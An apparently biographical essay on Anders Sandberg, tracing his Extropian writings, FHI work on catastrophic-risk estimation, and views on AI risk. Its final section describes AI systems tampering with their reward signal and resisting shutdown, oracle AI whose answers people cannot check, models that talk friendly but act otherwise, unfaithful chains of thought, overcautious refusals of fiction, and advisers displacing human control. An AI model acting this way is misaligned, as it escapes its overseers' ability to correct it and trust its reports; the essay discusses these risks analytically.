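# Anders Sandberg: From the Extropians to Research on Existential Risk

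## What Sandberg and the Extropians expected in the 1990s

Anders Sandberg (born 1972) is a Swedish computational neuroscientist and futurist who writes on human enhancement, the far future and the risk of human extinction. According to the University of Oxford's profile *Anders Sandberg*, he studied computer science at Stockholm University from 1991 and worked there from 1997 to 2003 on a doctorate about neural network models of memory. He came to Oxford in 2006 to study the ethics of enhancement. In 2007 he joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005. He stayed until FHI closed in 2024 and now works at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm.

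Sandberg was a public transhumanist a decade before he reached Oxford. Transhumanists believe people may and should use technology to extend their lives and abilities beyond present human limits. Extropianism was an optimistic branch of transhumanism that formed around the magazine *Extropy*, first published in 1988, and in the 1990s around the Extropy Institute and its mailing list. Sandberg still calls himself a transhumanist, so his writings from the 1990s help explain how his views developed. He wrote them before he began studying human survival professionally, and some are gloomier than the movement's reputation suggests.

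### The Extropians and their mailing list

The philosopher Max More supplied most of the doctrine. He used "extropy", in contrast to entropy, to mean a system's order, intelligence and capacity to grow. In the early 1990s he set out five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last of these meant order that arises from markets and voluntary cooperation without a central planner. Extropians tended to distrust the state, and they treated ageing, scarcity and confinement to one planet as engineering problems.

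They placed their hopes in a few technologies. Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed in the 1980s, would use molecule-sized machines to build objects atom by atom. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed computer model of a scanned brain, so that a person might continue as software. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human across most intellectual tasks. Many on the list thought these technologies would speed one another up and bring on a technological singularity, a predicted period in which machine or enhanced intelligence makes change too fast to foresee.

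Bostrom posted to the list for a few years as a student in London. In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023), where he apologised for a racist message he had sent to the list, he recalled that it was unmoderated and that a few interesting ideas appeared among much that was silly, mistaken or offensive. Other regulars included the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and the list's most insistent advocate of the singularity. Yudkowsky already found his fellow members too passive. When someone praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune* magazine, members debated introducing him to the group, but nobody wrote to him. Yudkowsky did so himself in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), explaining that "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people".

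That complaint hardly fits Sandberg, who did a good deal of the movement's practical work. He built a web directory of transhumanist resources, and IAmTranshuman's profile *Anders Sandberg* ranks it as perhaps his most important contribution to transhumanism, because many newcomers discovered the movement there in the 1990s. Its technology section, *The Technological Sphere*, ranged from nanotechnology and space colonies to "megascale engineering" and artefacts made of space-time. On the page *General Technology and Policy*, he linked to a 1997 British Telecom calendar of future technologies and remarked that many of its entries would likely be wrong but that even a few hits would have profound effects.

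He also chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association from 1996 to 2000. Sandberg (1999) told the Extropians in *Re: History of ExI and Foresight?* that it grew out of a mailing list run by Felix Ungman. Its members made it a formal nonprofit in 1996. They wrote a handbook, gave courses and seminars, and organised a conference, TransVision. Relying almost entirely on volunteers kept costs down but made progress slow. In 1998 Sandberg co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and he also served on the board of the Extropy Institute.

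### What already worried him

On 30 September 1996 the Australian writer Damien Broderick warned on the list that if everyone owned a machine that could assemble anything, some "demented or feckless brat" could order it to make nerve gas. He saw no remedy except strong authorities that would license dangerous uses and confine them to sealed laboratories. Sandberg (1996), in *Re: SCI and ECON Nanotech*, replied that such control would fail in the long run. Nuclear weapons have chokepoints that a government can guard, but he knew of none for nanotechnology. Even if no lunatic did anything horrible, there would still be governments, corporations and careless scientists to worry about. He proposed leaving Earth before the technology matured. "I'm actually worried about this," he wrote, and added, half joking, that he hoped the first people to move to orbit or the asteroid belt would have room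 for a computer scientist.

Others had come to the subject of extinction through a different argument, which Hanson was then developing. No civilisation has visibly spread through space, so some step between dead matter and an expanding civilisation must be close to impossible. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. We have been lucky if it lies in our past. In the same month as Sandberg's post, Hanson wrote in *Re: The Great Filter* that if it lies ahead, our chance of ever starting a wave of colonisation is about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, and Extropians ought to become "obsessively focused" on finding and avoiding disasters.

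Sandberg examined one such disaster in technical detail: "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever lies around them until they have consumed the living world. In January 1999 a list member argued reassuringly that if a simple runaway replicator were possible, evolution would have produced one already. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Major Technologies*, accepted the argument for biological organisms but rejected it for goo. He argued that evolution can only produce forms it can reach through a chain of viable intermediates, and that the chemistry of living cells cannot make diamond, the natural building material for such machines. Life never evolved spaceflight either, for the same reason. He and a co-author had sketched a diamond-like replicator, mostly from parts in Drexler's textbook *Nanosystems*, that looked tricky but feasible.

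He then gave reasons for calm. The device would have to find nutrients and survive bacteria, radiation and corrosive chemicals, and a version that could thrive in the human body would be even harder to make. But he also raised a slower danger that his correspondent had not considered. As far as he knew, nothing alive can digest diamond-like material, so even a bad replicator could slowly turn the biosphere into growing piles of diamond on the sea floor. He wanted people to study the risks of "insane things" to learn how dangerous the territory was, and to look for escape routes if disaster proved nearly impossible to avoid. He ended by saying, "I remain an optimist, though."

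AI troubled him less. In the March 2000 version of his directory's page on *Intelligent and Distributed Systems*, he noted the fear that machines would take over and treat people as slaves, pets or pests. He attributed part of this fear to "ordinary mammalian worries about competitors and xenophobia". He also raised a subtler problem, that an AI might surpass us and acquire goals we could not comprehend, and said that how to deal with truly nonhuman minds was unexplored. He gave as much space to the moral question of whether anyone may create an intelligent being that gladly works for its owner's benefit instead of its own.

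By the end of the decade some transhumanists wanted the movement to take the lead on risk. In August 1999 a contributor to the thread *Present dangers to transhumanism* argued that transhumanists should be the people who talk about destructive nanotechnology and malicious AI, as Drexler's Foresight Institute did for nanotechnology alone. The term "existential risk" followed in 2001, when Bostrom announced a paper on the subject to the list in a message titled *Existential Risks*. It means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Sandberg had been discussing such risks for years without the term, so his interest in them began before he went to Oxford. But his worries in the 1990s were not yet a research programme. He raised them in replies to other people's posts, focused mainly on nanotechnology, and saw escape as the remedy.

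### The singularity debate of 1998

Sandberg stated his expectations most fully in a debate that Hanson organised. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. As Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, hoping to settle the meaning of an idea that usually shifted in discussion. Thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and the Extropians list debated the idea for two weeks in September 1998. Vinge reduced his position to two claims, which Hanson posted to the list in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998): superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and it would bring progress that is qualitatively harder to understand than past advances.

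Sandberg thought people were using the word "singularity" for several things, and Broderick reports his distinctions in the collected comments on Vinge's singularity. In the "Transcension," humans become something entirely different and unknowable. At the "Inflexion Point," progress stops accelerating and begins to level off. The "Prediction Horizon" is only the date beyond which we cannot foresee much, which reflects our ignorance and doesn't imply anything godlike. Sandberg called the Transcension the most dangerous version because it leads people to conclude that nothing can be known about the world afterwards and to stop asking, much as believers do when they appeal to the will of God. He thought it also left many people feeling helpless.

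Sandberg hardly mentioned dates in his own contribution. He asked whether accelerating change would drive people apart. He reasoned that if having technology helps a group develop the next technology sooner, and technology grows faster than knowledge spreads, then the gaps between groups also grow exponentially. In the extreme case, one small group leaves everybody else behind. The outcome depends on the relative strength of growth and diffusion, and he went through the forces on each side. Trade, scientific publishing and the internet spread knowledge. Mobile phones, which Swedes had nicknamed the yuppie's teddy bear in the 1980s, had lost their snob value within about a decade. A breakaway group would also need specialists in every field, and he guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing on its own would be somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world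 economy.

He then asked what it would take for one technology to give its first owner practically unlimited power. The technology would have to overcome every other technology and even simple countermeasures such as hiding. The owner would need a lead long enough to prevent anyone from building a rival, and the means to detect every attempt. The owner would also have to be willing to use it against desperate opponents who might strike back irrationally. The United States had not met these conditions with nuclear weapons. He argued that superintelligent AI and nanotechnology would probably not meet them either, because competing groups and early prototypes would precede them.

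Bostrom leaned towards the opposite view in the same debate and suspected that there might not be several independent competing agents after the singularity. Sandberg was in effect predicting in 1998 what researchers now call a multipolar scenario, a future shaped by many interacting AI systems rather than one dominant system. Bostrom also assumed that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Few specialists would now accept that assumption so quickly, and the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend and value is called alignment. Bostrom did allow that a superintelligence could in principle devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a system. He used paperclips instead in later writing, and the paperclip maximiser has since become the standard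 thought experiment about a single superintelligence that destroys everything of value while pursuing a trivial goal.

In his piece, Sandberg warned against reading exponential curves as laws, using Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, as his example. He suggested that if nanoscale components arrived late, the industry might turn to many processors working in parallel instead of ever more powerful single ones. Chipmakers made that shift in the 2000s, and the neural networks that now dominate AI run on massively parallel hardware. Overall, he forecast continued growth and acceleration "at least for a few decades", which was modest for an Extropian.

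### Physics as a brake: the Jupiter brains

Yudkowsky once challenged the list to name any physical constraint on the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, that he could not refute. Sandberg replied, as recorded in Yudkowsky's post *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"* (1997), that the challenge was only useful if Yudkowsky used known physics or extrapolations clearly marked as such. Otherwise, Yudkowsky could always win by invoking a "pink unicorn force".

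Two years later, Sandberg (1999) examined the limits on "Jupiter brains" at length in *The physics of information processing superobjects*. This was the list's name for planet-sized computers that might house a single vast intellect or a whole society of software minds. Hanson (1999) announced the paper to the Extropians in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* and included its abstract, which lists the limits as density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication.

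The limit on communication takes only one formula, which the lecture notes *Matrioshka Brains*, based largely on Sandberg's paper, set out:

S = size / (time per operation × signal speed)

S is the number of elementary operations a component can complete while a signal crosses the whole system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres across, its cells take about a thousandth of a second per step, and nerve signals travel at up to 100 metres per second. That gives S = 0.1 / (0.001 × 100) = 1, so the brain can act as a single unit. A diamond-like machine could be about 10,000 kilometres across before pressure at its core broke the material. Its molecular components might switch in 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds and its signals travel at the speed of light. A signal would then take a thirtieth of a second to cross the machine, and each component could complete roughly thirty trillion operations in that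 time (S ≈ 3 × 10<sup>13</sup>).

A mind of that size therefore cannot think one thought at a time at full speed. It can either slow down enormously or split into regions that work mostly alone and exchange results at a slower pace. Wiring also takes up space. One of Sandberg's designs, Zeus, is a sphere of 9,000 kilometres. All its processors and memory fit into the outermost 1.35 kilometres, and communication links fill more than 99.9 per cent of the volume.

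He returned to the problem in January 2015, in the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, and gave more attention to heat. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but, without pumped coolant, loses it only through its surface. Setting heat production equal to heat loss gives a maximum radius R = 3σT<sup>4</sup>/P, where T is the surface temperature, P the heat produced per cubic metre and σ a physical constant. For a machine with the power density of a human brain, running at 3,600 kelvin, where molecular matter melts, R is about two kilometres. He concluded that planet-sized computers would have to run very slowly or serve mostly as storage, and that asteroid-sized ones would be far easier to build. All this is still wildly speculative engineering, but it shows that he was an enthusiast who wanted to find the limits of the idea.

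### His verdict on the forecasts

In a 2025 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Sandberg looked back at the list's predictions. He recalled that the Extropians had chatted excitedly about life extension, nanotechnology, space, AI and a singularity somewhere in the 2040s. They had expected change to accelerate, he said, and were "really wrong about the speed".

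Sandberg had expected biotechnology to deliver life extension much sooner. The field became big business only in the 2020s, with companies working on treatments that slow ageing in laboratory animals. Work on Drexler's nanotechnology stalled for a long time, and AI-assisted protein engineering is now arriving in its place.

The Extropians had dismissed NASA and the Russians as entrenched bureaucracies and assumed that cheap access to space would have to wait for new materials from nanotechnology. Instead, entrepreneurs built reusable rockets out of stainless steel before those materials arrived. Sandberg said that control technology and entrepreneurship had been missing.

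The Extropians were optimistic about AI but did not expect breakthroughs. The success of large neural networks in the 2010s surprised them, as it did everyone else. Sandberg, who had trained in neural networks himself, thinks the reasons for that success are still unclear.

Sandberg concludes from these misses that a futurist's predictions may come true in the wrong order, so he would rather understand what drives a technology, what holds it back, and which change elsewhere could remove that obstacle. Looking back helps, because one can ask why something failed in the 1990s but works now, and whether the same obstacle still blocks things that do not work yet. He held this preference earlier than the interview suggests, since his 1998 essay already weighed growth against diffusion and offered almost no dates. When he says "we" were wrong about the speed, he is judging the mood of the list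 and his own hopes more than his careful published work.

In 2025 Sandberg said he would not yet trust an AI to book him a flight, though he expected that to change within months or years, and he thought AI might cross a threshold of reliability in the next few years. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. The Extropians expected a singularity to come about in this way, through machines that help to build better machines. They predicted it for the 2040s, which once sounded like their wildest forecast, but it could happen sooner.

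## Why existential risk became his subject at Oxford

Sandberg got his job at Oxford through human enhancement. Bostrom, a fellow Extropian, had a grant that could pay a few people for three years, and he wanted researchers who would take on questions that had no settled method. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough describes how Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the philosophers who interviewed him, told them he could also design websites, and took up a desk at FHI in January 2006. The University of Oxford lists him as a researcher at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics for that first year and as an FHI fellow only from 2007. The two groups shared an office building and a project, ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of enhancement. The Oxford team worked on cognitive enhancement,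 which aims to improve abilities such as memory and attention.

In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the history he wrote when FHI closed, Sandberg (2024) openly acknowledges that funding influenced what its researchers studied. ENHANCE required papers and reports, but it also gave the researchers "a protected space" for the questions that interested them more. FHI then had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes studied less relevant topics to pay the bills. The order of the projects is therefore a poor guide to the order of the researchers' interests. Sandberg published on all three interests that took shape in those years: technologies that could change the human condition, disasters that could end or cripple humanity, and methods for thinking about such uncertain matters.

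### The institute moves on, and Sandberg partly stays

By 2010 the work on cognitive enhancement was winding down. Sandberg says existential risk and AI looked more urgent, and research on them seemed likely to have more effect. He also says the academic debate about enhancement had settled into fairly fixed positions, so another paper would change little. FHI generally tried to find a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, and leave it to others once a field had formed. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). AI safety became one of the institute's main subjects.

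Sandberg wrote this account of the institute's choice some fourteen years later. In it he mentions himself only as one of the members who continued with neuroethics, the ethics of intervening in the brain, after FHI's focus had moved. With colleagues at the Uehiro Centre, he wrote about drugs that might strengthen a couple's attachment or help someone fall out of love, and about the danger that such drugs could become a new form of "conversion therapy" for sexual minorities. He also co-wrote a 2013 review of ways to improve cognition without drugs.

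In June 2015 Sandberg answered a written questionnaire from the philosopher Antonio Diéguez, later published as *Looking to the future of technology and human being* (Sandberg and Diéguez 2020). When he described his research there, he still put enhancement first and risk second. His biography for the 2022 Nobel Week Dialogue lists risk first. The order is slight evidence, but it fits a shift in emphasis from enhancement to risk that took him years longer than it took FHI.

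### The 2008 conference and its survey

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held a conference in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008 on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious worldwide damage, with extinction as the extreme case. FHI described the subject on the conference website as one of its four research programmes, so it was formally part of the institute's research well before the enhancement work ended. Sandberg later called the meeting an important step in building an academic community around these risks.

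At the conference the participants filled in an informal questionnaire. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers to the question of how likely various disasters were before 2100:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
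| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but an engineered one forty times as likely to kill everybody. They feared nanotechnology weapons as much as AI, which shows the survey's age and matches Sandberg's worries in the 1990s. Some participants advised governments not to fund nanotechnology, AI and cognitive enhancement, while others wanted crash programmes to put these technologies in the right hands and use them against other dangers.

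Later writers on existential risk still quote the 19 per cent, though it only summarises guesses. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some of those blanks meant zero. They did not say how many people replied. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a danger more likely after seeing it broken down into separate causes. The respondents were attending a conference on catastrophes and probably worried about them more than other experts did.

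### When the safety argument may be wrong

A physicist at the same conference offered a far smaller number. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the main study of that danger, spoke of odds below 10<sup>-40</sup>. Three months later Sandberg and two colleagues circulated a paper on why nobody should take such figures at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, start from the fact that experts make mistakes. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it is giving the chance on the condition that its own argument is sound. The full probability has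 two parts:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is therefore the figure in the report, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument turns out to be flawed. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. Then:

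P(X) = (10<sup>-9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>-6</sup>

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second part, so if the disaster did happen, the report would most likely have contained a mistake.

One in a thousand is not too high a guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received the same scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on it.

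"Probing the Improbable" sorts the possible mistakes in a scientific argument into three kinds. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. The model can omit something that the theory covers. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test ignored the reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Finally, someone can make a mistake in the calculation even if the theory and model are sound. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

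Their test case is the LHC, but they first look at the safety argument for an older accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. The worry there was "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, because stars have survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. The argument took about thirty steps. If each step had even a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the physicists were trying to rule out.

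The experts had missed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival proves less than it seems to, because nobody is left to make observations on a destroyed planet. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed this in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the oversight was harmless.

Ord and colleagues had a higher opinion of the LHC study because Mangano and his co-author had combined three arguments. Black holes of this kind should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that got stuck in the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, the long lives of dense stars show that they could not consume the Earth quickly. Adding a second independent argument strengthens the case because both would have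 to fail for the case to fail.

Even so, they did not think the study settled the question. If society tolerated 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the second part of the formula would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, since 6.5 billion lives were at stake. If the study had only a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster given an error would still have to be under 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for so low a figure without further argument, but they expected the collider to start anyway.

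They also answered some objections. More uncertainty could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. Their argument is no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, since nobody can name a way for that to destroy the world, and not dropping it might do so just as easily. Their own paper may be mistaken, but even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that they are right, the estimate of one in a billion becomes about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

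The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), which they admit nobody knows how to measure. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the first example would be two in a billion, and the report would have been nearly right. The formula also matters only for very small probabilities. It hardly changes an estimate of 10 per cent, so the paper doesn't support the survey's 5 per cent for AI or nanotechnology.

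Sandberg kept returning to the problem of misleading evidence. In 2010 he, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković described the "anthropic shadow". Because people can only look back on a past that they survived, the historical record may make some catastrophes look rarer than they are. From 2013 he worked with the insurer Amlin on the danger that insurers relying on the same few catastrophe models will all make the same mistake. In 2017 he led a research programme on existential risk in Gothenburg.

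### Bostrom's case for safety over speed

Bostrom published FHI's best-known argument for putting extinction before other problems two years before he founded the institute. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with the idea, familiar to any Extropian, that the stars are burning energy a civilisation could be using. Bostrom assumes that our supercluster has 10<sup>13</sup> stars, that each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, and that a life lasts about a century. Every second of delay in settling those stars then loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If people can live as software, the loss is about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

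Bostrom argues that safety should take priority over speed in developing technology, because galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now could delay settlement by years or decades at most. If the future held one billion equally good years, a delay of ten million years would lose one per cent of it. Cutting the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would offset that loss. By the same calculation, a delay of a hundred years is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by more than one in ten million.

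The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living. It also assumes that their value adds up, so that twice as many good lives are about twice as good, and that a life does not count for much less because it comes later. Choices must be made by expected value, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. The most disputed assumption is that failing to create happy people is a loss.

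Bostrom also considers the "person-affecting" view, on which we should care mainly about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person alive in 2003, which is terrible but comparable in scale to poverty and disease. If some of them might live long enough to enjoy the great future, perhaps through a breakthrough against ageing, then reaching it quickly also matters, because more of them will die the longer it takes. This is close to the position of a transhumanist who hopes to escape death. Such a person and a cautious FHI researcher could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how fast to go, because they differ on whose lives count.

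Waiting also has a greater downside than the sum suggests. Sandberg (2017) examined the timing of risks in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an internal FHI paper that he posted on his blog Andart II. He distinguished "state risks", such as asteroids, which continue year after year, from "transition risks", which humanity faces once, at a particular step. Under a constant state risk of r per year, the chance of surviving t years is e<sup>-rt</sup>.

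If the risk of extinction were 0.2 per cent a year, an invented figure, humanity would have a 67 per cent chance of surviving 200 years. Halving the risk now would raise that chance to 82 per cent, while halving it a century from now would raise it only to 74 per cent. Sandberg therefore wants to reduce state risks as early as possible. He would put off a dangerous transition, perhaps for ever, if it would not lower them. If it would, he wants it sooner, provided that hurrying does not make it more dangerous, because humanity remains exposed to the state risks while it waits.

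He declined to fill in real numbers because he did not think anyone knew enough to draw up a mortality table for the species. The evidence on civilisations that he has discussed since suggests a constant rate of collapse. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that civilisations seem to have a half-life and that their risk of collapse does not rise with age. He blamed most collapses on bad luck.

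### His own reasons

In these sources Sandberg does not say that *Astronomical Waste* persuaded him to work on existential risk. It cannot have started his concern, since he was already worrying about runaway nanotechnology on the Extropians list seven years before the paper appeared. In 2008 Ord and his co-authors, including Sandberg, made a related point when they wrote that the loss of all future generations "may well be the greatest" of the harms from the Earth's destruction. But they set this point aside and based their calculation on the 6.5 billion people then alive.

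Sandberg came closest to explaining this in 2015, while discussing climate change with Diéguez. He considered climate change important but unlikely to threaten humanity's long-term potential. He remarked that people might be surprised to find transhumanists so worried about existential risk, but said the worry "follows naturally" from their other beliefs for two reasons. First, if the human condition can change deeply, it can also change for the worse or disappear, and if our actions influence it, we are responsible for the result. Second, if the future can hold tremendous value, threats to it are more serious.

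The first reason does not depend on settling a supercluster or adding up future lives. The second is Bostrom's argument without the calculations. Sandberg offered both as reasons for transhumanists in general and did not say which had motivated him, or when.

Other answers in the same interview show how he could hold both outlooks. He would not mourn *Homo sapiens* if it gradually turned into something better, any more than we mourn *Homo erectus*, but a disaster that left no successors would be different. He suggested that personal identity "might be overrated as a guide", and that a future full of beings with grand, meaningful lives might matter more than whether any of them are continuations of ourselves. This is closer to Bostrom's total view than to the person-affecting one. Still, he has not given up on his own survival. Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced him in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg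 on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* as a man whose insurance will pay to have him frozen after death.

He also described a belief, common among transhumanists, that links survival to enhancement more directly. Philosophers have failed for millennia to settle what is ultimately valuable, so humanity may have to survive until somebody does, or create greater minds that can help. On this reasoning, extinction is bad even if we are unsure what is ultimately valuable.

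His later explanations add more reasons. In *Global and existential risks*, lecture slides from 2022 or later, Sandberg counts the lost future lives as one harm among several. He also lists the years taken from people now alive, the loss of all human culture, the broken continuity of humanity, and the disappearance of anyone able to value anything. Someone who rejects Bostrom's calculation could still accept several of these. In the 2024 history, Sandberg presents the argument of *Astronomical Waste* as following from one family of ethical views, and he notes that reasoning from tiny probabilities and enormous stakes can lead to decisions that look irrational. He adds that this problem applies to research into the more exotic existential risks, some of which he had studied.

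Besides extinction, Sandberg feared that humanity might survive but lose its potential. In *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity*, a New Modality interview from his years at FHI, he said he dreaded a future stuck forever in something uniform, painful or bad. The coral reef in the title is his picture of the opposite, a future that stays open-ended and keeps changing.

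## How Sandberg sees the danger from AI

Sandberg's early writing on AI risk dealt with a single machine, such as a paperclip maximiser, that would make the future almost as uniform as imaginable. By 2025 he thought disaster was more likely to come from a society full of well-behaved machines. In November 2026 he again warned that one winner might leave everyone else behind.

### The paperclipper and the oracle

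In February 2011 Sandberg published *Why We Should Fear the Paperclipper* on his blog Andart. People often object to the paperclip thought experiment by saying that a truly intelligent machine would notice how silly its goal was. Sandberg examined this objection using AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computation, but its definition is exact enough to reason about. If AIXI controlled a 3D printer and its reward depended on the number of paperclips, nothing in its definition would make it evaluate whether paperclips are worth having, and people would matter to its plans only as help, hindrance or raw material.

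Readers pointed out a technical weakness in the story. AIXI maximises the reward signal it receives, not the number of paperclips in the world. A clever enough AIXI could disconnect the printer and feed itself the highest possible signal. It might still be dangerous, since it could act against anyone able to switch the signal off. Sandberg did not take the story as a forecast. He ended by saying that if such a system did cause harm in reality, he expected the mistake to be harder to foresee.

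One way to try to limit the danger from AI is to let it do nothing except answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined such an "oracle AI" in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason to think that human-level intelligence was the upper limit, and they feared that a superintelligent system with flawed motives would have great power over the future. They considered various ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One difficulty is that people act on the answers they get, and they may be unable to check an answer from something much more intelligent than they are.

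### Brain emulation and opaque minds

Another early worry conflicted with Sandberg's enthusiasm for whole brain emulation, for which he and Bostrom had written a technical roadmap in 2008. In the 2025 Future of Life Institute interview he still called emulation one of his "pet ideas" and a good way for biological humans to become posthuman, if a long list of scientific and philosophical assumptions holds.

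A faithful emulation of a person would start out with that person's values. But the research it requires, scanning brains and working out how their circuits compute, could also help engineers build "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the brain without copying anyone in particular. Such a system might have a brain's abilities but not the character of any actual person. It would be hard to align because its knowledge would be spread over a huge network of connections that nobody could read. Sandberg recalled that many at FHI long saw this as a reason to avoid brain scanning and emulation.

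Opaque AI was developed anyway, in the form of large language models. These owe little to biological simulation, but they are enormous neural networks, and Sandberg said that "we ended up in that world". Avoiding brain emulation can therefore no longer prevent opaque AI, though better brain data might still make such systems more capable.

### What language models changed

When Sandberg and others began thinking about AI safety in the late 1990s, they pictured systems based on logic programming, in which people write explicit rules, or on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. They thought it might be extremely hard even to get such a system to understand that humans exist. Language models learn from human writing, and Sandberg found it "surprisingly easy" to get a fair amount of alignment from this training. He said these models are already embedded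 in our social world, maybe even too much.

Sandberg doesn't take AI models' polite answers as proof that they are safe. A model may describe itself as friendly and law-abiding and then behave differently when it takes actions in the world. He has similar doubts about the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer. It may not be the process that led to the answer, even if it looks illuminating. Sandberg compared it to a judge's written reasons. A judge often decides partly on considerations left out of the written reasons, but those reasons are still useful because other people can test them, and the judgment fails if they are invalid.

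He would treat a superintelligence's explanations the same way. If it justified its advice with a theorem in economics, he could run the proof through a proof checker without understanding the economics. If it showed him a video, he could ask another AI that did not know the original question whether the video was fake. He expects this to work better for facts about the material world than for ethics or emotions, where a clever system could more easily invent a convincing story. He is also excited that researchers are learning to read what happens inside neural networks, but he still calls alignment a very hard problem.

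Models also pick up the values of particular people. Sandberg's example is a novelist whose AI helps until the sex scene and then refuses. He blames American companies' fear of lawsuits and bad reviews, and suspects that European companies would have been more relaxed about sex and stricter about violence. If writers then leave such scenes out, the next models will be trained on a tamer internet and the restriction will become harder to undo, so a whole culture could narrow without anyone intending it.

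### A disaster made of aligned parts

Sandberg still considers a paperclip maximiser physically possible. But in 2025 he said that "most of the real risk" came from multipolar scenarios, in which the individual AIs are fairly well aligned, very useful and not terribly dangerous. He called the following his favourite disaster scenario.

Sandberg's scenario starts with companies whose AI advisers give very good advice, including to fire managers who ignore it. Companies that follow this advice perform better, so competition spreads the practice even if no AI is seeking power. Governments change more slowly because they face fewer new rivals, but a president who ignores a superb AI adviser is at a disadvantage against one who listens.

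The need for speed also moves decisions to software. Sandberg described drone systems that find the right angle and repeatedly prompt the pilot for permission to shoot, leaving the pilot only to approve and take the blame. He has heard military people say they want to keep humans in the loop but will have to remove them if their adversaries do.

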